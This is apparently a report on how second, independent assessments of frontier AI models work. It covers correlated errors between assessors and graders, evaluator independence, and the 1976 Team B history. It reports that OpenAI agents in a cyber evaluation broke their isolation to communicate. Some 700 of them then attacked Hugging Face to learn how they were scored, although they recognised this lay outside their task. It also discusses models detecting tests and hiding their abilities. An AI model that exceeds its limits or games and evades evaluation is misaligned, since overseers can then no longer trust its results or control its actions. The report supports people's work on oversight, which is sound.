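An unfinished test like this takes up an evaluator's time without changing the estimate of r, the chance that the system is dangerous despite the developer's finding. The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra went better because OpenAI fixed the DNA-screening problem early enough for SecureBio to test the updated variant. Schedules for second assessments should therefore include time to test fixes, especially since a hurried fix may introduce a new fault.

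### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and was on contract to METR.

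The three researchers investigated how the agents behaved, why they joined the attack and how they worked together. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The researchers' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they said that the records were incomplete. OpenAI then offered a broader set, which they examined on 15 and 16 August. The researchers had taken a name that appeared throughout the messages for a phase of the agents' project. During the last visit, they learned that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much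 of the work. A report published after the first two days would probably have contained that mistake.

The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Stealing the answers seemed to be a less important aim. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment. These findings matter for a hazard assessment because they suggest that faults in a test can contribute to dangerous behaviour, and that a model may recognise a limit and still exceed it.

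This inquiry was not a second assessment of OpenAI's account. OpenAI was still investigating while the researchers were there, and it wrote its own report, which they didn't see before publication. Checking that report's claims was not part of their job. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside inquiry, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it appears, and the arrangement only superficially resembles the competitive analysis that intelligence agencies used.

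OpenAI also set the inquiry's scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The researchers therefore couldn't determine whether OpenAI's response would prevent another attack. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would cover whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures addressed the causes.

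OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but the admission suggests that a published report can be milder than it would have been if its writers didn't need to be invited again.

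### Why the results do not give an error rate

In the five cases that repeated the developer's question, the second assessor confirmed one finding, corrected two and could not settle the other two.

| What the developer had concluded | Second assessor | Result | Effect on the developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | AISI | Confirmed, on an easier target than a real network | None needed |
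| GPT-6 Astra is below Critical in biology | SecureBio | Inconclusive on that level | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra stays within its scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Corrected, since the reverse was true in one simulation | Release went ahead |
| ChatGPT Agent's protections are adequate | CAISI | Corrected, with two new flaws | Security improvements |
| GPT-5.5's final safeguards block serious cyber misuse | AISI | Inconclusive | Release went ahead |

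The second assessment corrected the developer in two of these five cases (40%), but five cases are too few to estimate how often developers are wrong. Even if the cases were a random sample of all second assessments, the 95% confidence interval for the share that correct the developer would run from about 5% to 85%.

The count also depends on which cases it includes. METR broadly agreed with the developers about Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research and about GPT-5.6 Sol's level of self-improvement, despite the dispute over how to score Sol's test. Adding those two cases would raise the number of confirmations from one to three. Including reviews of methods would add corrections. Reviewers persuaded OpenAI to change its tests of gpt-oss, and METR found that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

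The five cases are also not independent. All of them concern OpenAI, three concern the same model, and AISI was the second assessor in three. They therefore provide almost no evidence about how often Google DeepMind or a Chinese developer makes a mistake. The corrections also differ in kind. CAISI found specific flaws that engineers could repair, whereas AISI showed that a general claim about a model's behaviour failed in one setting.

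*Frontier AI auditing* observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

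This selection could bias the count in either direction. Suppose that outsiders do 100 second assessments and correct the developer in 10 of them. If 80% of the corrections are published because they are newsworthy, but 20% of the other results are, readers will see 8 corrections among 26 results, or 31%. If instead developers discourage publication of unfavourable results, and 40% of the corrections and 80% of the other results are published, readers will see 4 corrections among 76 results, or about 5%. The true share is 10% in both examples, and readers who saw only the published results could not tell which kind of selection had occurred.

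## When assessors share data, methods or access

An outside evaluator who agrees with the developer that a model is safe may have made the same mistake as the developer. For example, both may have used the same set of questions, which leaves out the dangerous skill. A common-cause error is a mistake that two assessors both make because they depend on the same thing. Agreement between assessors is therefore weaker evidence of safety when they share more of their data, methods or access.

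### What agreement is worth

How often two assessors miss the same danger depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ (rho). It is 0 if one assessor's miss has no bearing on whether the other misses, and 1 if they always miss the same dangers. If each misses a dangerous system with probability p, the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that both assessors would miss the problem if their errors were independent, and the rest comes from the correlation. The formula gives the same result as if the second assessor copied the first one's answer in a fraction ρ of cases and worked independently in the others.

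If p is 20%, the share of dangerous systems that both assessors miss is 4% when their misses are independent and 12% when the correlation is 0.5. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the first assessor passed 40 dangerous systems and 720 safe ones. The table shows what a second, equally accurate assessor adds, assuming the two assessors' false alarms are independent.

| Correlation between misses | Dangers that both miss | Dangers the second assessor catches, out of 40 | Chance of danger after two clean results | Loss that justifies the second assessment |
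|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32 | 1.2% | 46.3 units |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24 | 2.4% | 61.7 units |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16 | 3.6% | 92.5 units |
| 0.75 | 16% | 8 | 4.7% | 185 units |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second assessor still catches 16 dangerous systems, but d in the decision rule falls from 80% to 40%. The work and the false alarms cost as much as before, so each catch costs twice as much.

If the false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5, the second assessor raises 36 new false alarms instead of 72, and the loss needed to justify the second assessment falls from 92.5 to 70 units. But agreement that a system is dangerous becomes weaker evidence. Two assessors who each raise a false alarm on 10% of safe systems would both do so on 1% of them if they were independent, but on 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5. False alarms could be correlated if, for example, both assessors relied on the same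 badly designed biology questions.

### Why separate work fails on the same cases

Two assessors' misses can be correlated even if the assessors don't share data or talk to each other, because some dangers are harder to detect than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved this for computer programs. Engineers who need very reliable software, for example in flight control, sometimes have several teams write the same program separately. They run all the versions at once and use the majority's output. They hope that when one program fails, the others will rarely fail on the same input.

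Eckhardt and Lee imagined choosing programmers at random from a large population. They measured an input's difficulty by the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on that input is the square of this share. Averaged over all inputs, this chance equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance in difficulty. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

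The same reasoning applies to assessors of AI systems. Suppose that half of all dangerous systems are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each assessor has a 40% chance of missing each of the others. Each assessor then misses 20% of dangerous systems on average. Two assessors both miss 16% of the hard cases, which is 8% of all dangerous systems, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Their misses have a correlation of 0.25, even though neither copied the other, because a miss by the first assessor is a sign that the case is hard. With a third assessor, all three would miss 3.2% of dangerous systems, compared with 0.8% under independence.

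Eckhardt and Lee's numerical example shows how large the difference can get. About 99% of the inputs caused no program to fail, and even the hardest caused only 10% of programs to fail. Engineers would need 17 programs to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but they would calculate that five were enough if they assumed the programs failed independently.

A majority vote can make errors more likely. If more than half of the programs fail on some input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong about it. Similarly, if most evaluators would miss a subtle ability, a majority vote would tend to overrule the one team that found it, so one well-supported finding of danger should count for more than several teams finding nothing.

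Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from one population, but assessors with very different methods may find different things hard. Suppose half of the dangers appear when a model answers questions, and the other half only when it uses tools. One assessor misses 40% of the dangers in answers and none of the dangers in tool use, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but they never miss the same danger. An assessor with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than one who is merely independent.

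### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

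Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests, eight programs failed together. The common faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't just picked them up from the same lecturer. Some faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. For example, more than one student checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

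About half of the faults affected at least two programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggested is that compilers and ordinary testing catch individual slips, so the faults that remain are mostly common misconceptions. If the same is true of AI evaluators, working more carefully would reduce the number of problems each one misses, but a larger proportion of the remaining misses would be shared.

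The experiment annoyed people who had promoted the technique. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at UCLA, and some of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes them as arguing that the programs were too small, the testing was inadequate and the development process was too casual. UCLA's own study used a stricter process, and its team found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before accepting the programs.

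Knight and Leveson replied that two programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults. The important thing is how often they fail together, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the UCLA team had tested this. A later study led by a NASA researcher did test it, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and again found that the failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was part of that team. This seems a good answer to the complaint about the process. The complaint about size is stronger, since no program was longer than about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson had cautioned in the original paper that the result might not extend to other applications.

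Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models, which produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

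But combining the programs still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Most of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed unusual mistakes but not those that many programs shared. A second assessor probably helps in much the same way, catching another team's slips more reliably than mistaken beliefs that everyone in the field holds.

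### Why adding more assessors soon stops helping

Hiring more evaluators may add little information if they share data, methods or access. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this smaller number tends to be remarkably low.

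The simplest case is a numerical measurement, such as a benchmark score. If n evaluators are equally accurate and every pair of their errors has correlation ρ, the average of their results is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. At a correlation of 0.5, two evaluators are worth 1.3 independent ones, and ten are worth 1.8. Even a thousand would not be worth two. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit rises to ten. Making a few evaluators less alike can therefore improve the result more than hiring many similar ones.

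Shared evidence creates the same problem, but readers can sometimes correct for it. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) considers how to combine the opinions of experts who share some information. Suppose that two reports each rest on 30 interviews, 20 of which are the same. Together they draw on 40 interviews, although they seem to offer 60. If the reports list the interviews they share, the reader can allow for the overlap. If an outside review of Mythos 5.1 consulted the same three chemical-weapons experts as Anthropic, the two assessments together would still rest on three experts' opinions.

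### What AI evaluators have in common

Good tests take a long time to write, so evaluators often use the same sets of questions. Everyone who uses a set will overestimate a model if the questions have leaked into its training data, and will miss any important skill the questions leave out. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, appears in several of the studies and assessments described earlier, so any fault in its questions or answers would affect all of them.

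Shared agent software can hide an ability in the same way. The original ARC-AGI-3 software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so a second laboratory using the same software would probably have got a similarly low score and confirmed the first result.

Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer lets them use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what they need into access to the model, information about it and time. At the lowest of its three levels, evaluators can send requests and read the outputs, with minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they also get limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information. At the highest, they can examine everything and retrain the model. Most outside evaluators have only the lowest level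 of model access, and they often can't verify what the developer tells them.

Two evaluators who work under the same limits may miss the same things. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an ability takes two weeks to draw out, neither would have found it, however different their methods were. Developers also often give evaluators a version of the model trained to answer any request, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. If that training has damaged some of the model's skills, everyone who tests that version will underestimate those skills in the original.

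Finally, outsiders may rely on the developer's own results, as METR partly did with GPT-5.6 Sol. That was sensible, since the alternative was to ignore relevant evidence, but an error in OpenAI's scores would have affected both assessments. Two teams can still interpret the same data differently, as the CIA's analysts and Team B did in 1976, but neither will notice if the data are wrong.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

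Evaluators increasingly use language models to score answers and read long records. Several recent measurements suggest that two evaluators' scores are not independent even when they use different models for this work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. When wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. More accurate models would be expected to share more errors if progress mainly removes unusual mistakes.

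*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure on a test of legal knowledge, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, so correlated errors don't account for all of this gap. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model usually had the correct answer. An evaluator who uses several graders should therefore check the cases where they disagree instead of accepting the majority's score.

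The models' forecasting errors are also alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for measurements, three sources with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The comparison with humans is rough, because some of the models' correlation may come from events that nobody could have foreseen and the human range comes from other research.

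Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for scoring others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own company. Models better than the judge scored too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge had the wrong answer.

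Marking down better models is the more worrying error in tests of dangerous abilities. A new frontier model will often be more capable than the model that grades it. If the grader marks a correct but unfamiliar answer as wrong, the evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the ability, and a second evaluator using the same grader will agree. Graders that use a scoring guide written by experts should make fewer of these mistakes. Evaluators can also have people grade a sample of the answers, mainly ones the grader rejected.

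Changing the grader's instructions probably won't make the two assessments much more independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. If the same is true of grading, two evaluators should at least use graders from different companies.

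### Models that recognise a test

Even assessors who share no questions, software or graders have to test the same model. If it behaves differently whenever it detects a test, they may all get the same misleading result. This is a practical concern, since Apollo Research put GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested at 41.1%. That figure doesn't measure how often assessments miss a problem, because a model can detect a test and still perform as well as it can, or detect one without any visible sign.

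Suppose that 10% of dangerous models recognise every test and hide their abilities. Each assessor misses about 11% of the rest, independently of the other assessors, and so misses about 20% of dangerous models overall. Two assessors will both miss about 11% of the dangerous models, and ten assessors will all miss about 10%. Adding assessors beyond the second can therefore reduce the share missed by only about one percentage point.

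Varying the tests should help if a model recognises them by particular clues, such as invented company names or unrealistically tidy files. Evaluators who build their test environments separately are less likely to leave the same clues. Variation would help less if the model could recognise a test from something evaluators can't easily change, such as the dangerous request itself.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that a model's behaviour can vary with its setting, so tests that look only at outputs can't cover everything it might do. They recommend letting outside evaluators inspect the model's internal activity, which might reveal a harmful ability that the model doesn't display. Evaluators can also alter that activity, for example to make the model more cautious, and measure how its outputs change. They could similarly suppress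 the model's signs of recognising a test and check whether it performs better.

This kind of access is valuable because it can give the second assessment different weaknesses from the first. But even developers have limited insight into how their models work, as Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge, so if these methods found no problems, that would be only weak evidence of safety.

### Why some sharing is worthwhile

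Two assessors who share nothing may be unable to explain why they disagree. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the field lacks technical standards, so evaluators design and analyse their tests inconsistently and their results are hard to compare. For example, OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol was better at staying within its instructions. Their tests differed in several ways, and the published results don't show how much each difference affected the rankings.

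Disagreements between evaluators would be easier to explain if they had a small set of tasks in common. Suppose two evaluators both run 30 common tasks and 70 of their own. If their results match on the common tasks and differ on the rest, the private tasks probably account for the difference. If the results differ on the common tasks too, the evaluators can exchange records and grade each other's runs. If the gap disappears when both use the same grader, the difference came from grading. Otherwise, they can compare their prompts, tools and copies of the model.

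Sharing can also make an assessor better at finding dangers. Suppose that the developer misses 20% of dangerous systems and an outsider working without its help misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss 8% of the systems. With the developer's advice on how to get the best performance out of the model, the outsider's miss rate falls to 20%, but its misses become correlated with the developer's. If that correlation is 0.25, both still miss 8%, so the advice helps only when the correlation is below 0.25 and does harm when it is above. SecureBio's decision to accept suggestions from OpenAI was therefore reasonable if OpenAI mainly explained how to run the model, but it would be harder to defend if the suggestions steered SecureBio towards OpenAI's own tests.

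Common standards can go too far in the same way. In the UCLA study, programmers received a 64-page specification that prescribed some of the algorithms exactly. It also required the programs to produce the same intermediate results, which further restricted how the programs could work. The UCLA team later acknowledged that part of the specification was too detailed. A standard for AI assessments would work better if it fixed the question, the model version and how evaluators report results, and left most of the tasks and methods to the evaluators.

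### Answering separately, then comparing

Assessors can get most of the benefits of both independence and sharing by doing the work in two stages:

1. The assessors agree on the question, the capability threshold and the version of the model.
2. Each chooses its own tasks and methods. The developer may explain how to run the model, but keeps its scores and its verdict to itself.
3. Each gives its answer to someone outside both teams, along with its confidence and its test conditions. That person releases neither answer until both are in.
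4. The assessors exchange their prompts, records and scoring rules, rerun parts of each other's tests and try to explain any difference.
5. Either can change its answer, but both the original and the revised answers stay in the report.

The last step matters because people may change their minds just to fit in with the group, as some forecasters in the biology survey may have done. A published record of the first answers at least shows readers where the assessors disagreed before they talked.

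Many breast-cancer screening programmes have two specialists read each mammogram, and they face a similar choice about whether the second should see the first's conclusion. If the second reading is blinded, any disagreement is visible and someone else can settle it. In unblinded reading, the second specialist can see the first opinion and may defer to it. A specialist who deferred in a quarter of cases would create a correlation of 0.25 between two otherwise independent readers, and the records would not show that this had happened.

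Unblinded reading also has an advantage, because the second specialist can look again at a spot the first one marked and perhaps recognise a cancer that both would have been unsure about alone. The two-stage procedure keeps this advantage, since the assessors study each other's evidence after they have answered. But it takes longer than either kind of reading, and SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra would have left almost no time to exchange evidence.

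Blinding is most useful when the answer depends on judgment, as Anthropic's CB-2 finding on Mythos 5.1 did. It matters less for a result that anyone can check, such as whether a model broke into AISI's simulated network. Even then, an assessor who knows the developer has found a dangerous ability may keep trying longer than one who expects to find nothing. A public announcement can also make blinding impossible. Anyone who began testing Astra after OpenAI's statement of 7 August could have known what the company was inclined to conclude.

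The main limitation of keeping answers separate is that it prevents only copying. Knight and Leveson's students worked apart, but their programs still failed on the same inputs about ten times as often as chance would predict. If both assessors have a poor copy of the model, or the model hides its abilities from everyone, they can follow all five steps and both be wrong.

Screening programmes can test which kind of reading works better, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. AI evaluators rarely get such clear feedback, but they could get some by testing models with deliberately planted faults. If two assessors each missed 20 of 100 faults, about four misses in common would suggest that they were independent, and 12 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. Comparing blinded pairs of assessors with unblinded pairs would show how much of the correlation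 came from copying.

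## Choosing the second team and settling conflicting results

Even if two teams work separately, the second opinion may not be fair, because whoever picks the second team can largely decide what it will find. The US government faced this problem in 1976, when three panels of outsiders re-examined the data behind the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces, the long-range nuclear weapons that could reach the United States. The panels had quite different results, though people usually call the exercise "Team B", as if there had been only one panel.

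### Three panels and one predictable answer

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who thought the official estimates underrated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford for a competitive analysis. Colby persuaded Ford to let the agencies finish their current estimate first. The board studied it, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then hard-liners in Ford's party were challenging his candidacy, and he gave in, according to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, a history of the estimates. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed to the exercise.

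The main official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Two panels took technical subjects, air defence and missile accuracy, and the third took the much vaguer question of what Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for. Members of the advisory board helped choose the panellists, who included well-known critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union. One of these critics was General Graham, who had experimented with devil's advocates in 1974.

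The panels and the official drafters worked mostly apart, then met formally three times after the panels had written their first drafts. On the technical questions, both sides made concessions, and the committee thought the two technical panels had clearly been useful. The meetings on Soviet objectives were more heated and settled less. The organisers had drawn the panel on Soviet objectives from one segment of opinion, and in the committee's view this predetermined the outcome. That panel also spent much of its time criticising estimates from earlier years, although the organisers had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

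The panel's instructions were also one-sided. According to the excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, it had to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the official estimates suggested, but not whether a case could be made that they were less ambitious.

The agencies weakened their position by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Then somebody leaked details to the press, which printed a garbled and one-sided version. One article in December 1976 cited the view that the challenge had completely reversed the official estimate, but the committee said this was wrong. The committee did not find out who leaked the details.

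### What the senators disagreed about

Gary Hart, one of three senators who added their own views to the report, thought the competitive analysis did little more than disguise a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the official side already included dissenters. The Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department, and any participating department could object to all or part of it. In his view, outsiders with known opinions and a position to defend had intimidated people with more balanced opinions.

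Malcolm Wallop replied that the official estimates had long confined dissent to "little footnotes". The estimates had predicted first that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, and then that it would not substantially exceed the American number, and had been wrong both times. He also objected to the committee's decision not to judge which side was right. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge the process without checking whether the estimate was right.

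Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of panellists, arguing that if the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been misleading, it made sense to pick people who disagreed with those estimates. He added that anyone who dislikes a panel's findings, including the officials it criticises, will call the panel biased.

Moynihan's argument works for a devil's advocate, whose readers know the advocate was told to take one side. It works less well for a panel whose conclusion readers will treat as a second answer to the question. If everyone could have predicted that conclusion from the list of members, it added very little information, though the arguments for it could still be good.

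### What Soviet records showed

Wallop's test, accuracy, became easier to apply when Soviet archives opened. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of a senior Soviet defence-industry adviser to check what US intelligence had believed about Soviet missiles. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle around the target in which half its warheads would land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile.

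| Soviet missiles | Official US estimate before Team B | Official US estimates afterwards | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with several independently aimed warheads | 470 m | About 400 m | 650 to 700 m |
| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 280 m, expected in the early 1980s | 220 to 280 m | About 350 to 430 m |

The official estimate was already too alarming, and after the accuracy panel challenged it, the agencies made it even less accurate. This was one of the panels the committee had praised. A courteous exchange between well-matched experts evidently doesn't guarantee a better answer.

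The change of 70 metres made little difference on its own. But together with other overestimates, it contributed to American fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy almost all land-based US missiles. Podvig calculates that Soviet forces barely reached the necessary capability in 1991, ten years after US intelligence believed they had it.

The panel on objectives had concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Podvig found instead that the Soviet programme concentrated on surviving an attack and being able to retaliate, for example with hardened silos, mobile missiles and early-warning systems. Technical records are better evidence about missiles than about leaders' private hopes, but they give the panel's conclusion little support.

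The advisory board still had good reason to want a challenge, because the earlier estimates of missile numbers had been too low. But it wrongly assumed that any remaining error must also be on the low side. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake with a developer that once missed a dangerous ability but has since become too cautious.

### Conditions for a fair second team

The committee recommended that outside critics continue to review estimates, but in broadly representative groups that the organisers monitored more strictly. A mixed panel may settle on a bland compromise, which is what Wallop and Moynihan disliked about the official estimates. Letting members write separate conclusions would reduce this risk. A panel reviewing a disputed AI finding could include one person who expects the finding to be too reassuring and one who expects it to be too alarming.

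Both sides should also agree on the question in advance, and someone outside the team should make sure the team answers it. This would have kept the panel on Soviet objectives from drifting into old estimates. But whoever writes the question can leave out the most important part. OpenAI's four embedded assessors have clearly defined subjects, yet Mowshowitz notes that none is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The evaluators should therefore help write the question and be able to ask for changes if they find something unexpected.

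In 1976 the outsiders had higher standing than the analysts they were debating. In AI, the developer's senior scientists usually have higher standing than the small outside team questioning them. The 1976 panels also had the same data as the official drafters, whereas AI evaluators often see much less than the developer. Equal standing in AI therefore depends mainly on evaluators having access to the evidence and enough time to study it.

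The last condition is that the team must be free to find less danger as well as more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is more dangerous than its developer says. A team that looks only for danger might report a problem with 95% of the models that are more dangerous than claimed and 90% of those that aren't. A report from that team would raise the chance only to 31%. A fairer team might report a problem with 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. It would miss more of the dangerous models, but its report would be much more informative, raising the chance to 63%.

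The presidential commission on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons said in 2005 that contrarian teams shouldn't always take the harder line. In AI, an evaluator known for finding dangers has a reason to keep finding them. Whoever commissions the work could counter this by giving as much credit for exposing a false alarm as for exposing a missed danger.

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

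Critics of the official estimates helped to pick the B teams, but AI developers usually pick their own assessors, so the bias is more likely to favour the developer. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors and, in many cases, approves each member of their teams. One of the four, Goodfire, reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. Refusing the offer shows some independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer would have a reason to please it.

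A government could choose the evaluators or at least decide who is qualified. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would provide for independent verification organisations. Under Fathom's original proposal, the government would license such groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC reports that California's governor has signed two related bills, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. Licensing would exclude unqualified evaluators, but if developers could choose among the licensed ones, they could still pick the most lenient. It would be safer for the regulator to assign evaluators or draw them at random.

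METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, which avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access and free computing. A fixed fee meets the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that payment not depend on the findings, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to write a harsh report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

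Personal ties are harder to avoid than payments. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that includes questions about such conflicts. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account, even though it remains, and helps whoever chooses a second team to avoid one with the same ties as the first.

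### Who may edit the report

A developer has legitimate reasons to remove some details, such as trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the removed parts matter to the conclusions.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is similar in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the pilot.

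The rule on interviews gives OpenAI more control. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken, and an unchecked remark shouldn't become a published finding. But it lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of a true statement that would embarrass it, and readers would learn only that something was missing. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving the unedited report to a board committee or a regulator, who could check whether the missing parts were really confidential.

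### Who may talk to the evaluator

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, which may save weeks of searching. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. This would probably deter a worried employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model architecture. Employees are likely to speak more freely when they can share anything the company hasn't forbidden than when they need its approval before sharing anything.

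People at OpenAI disagreed about the limits, and on 1 October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI had been investigating a leak about the design of GPT-6 Astra and suspected the three researchers of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had helped METR with its inquiry. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to him. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

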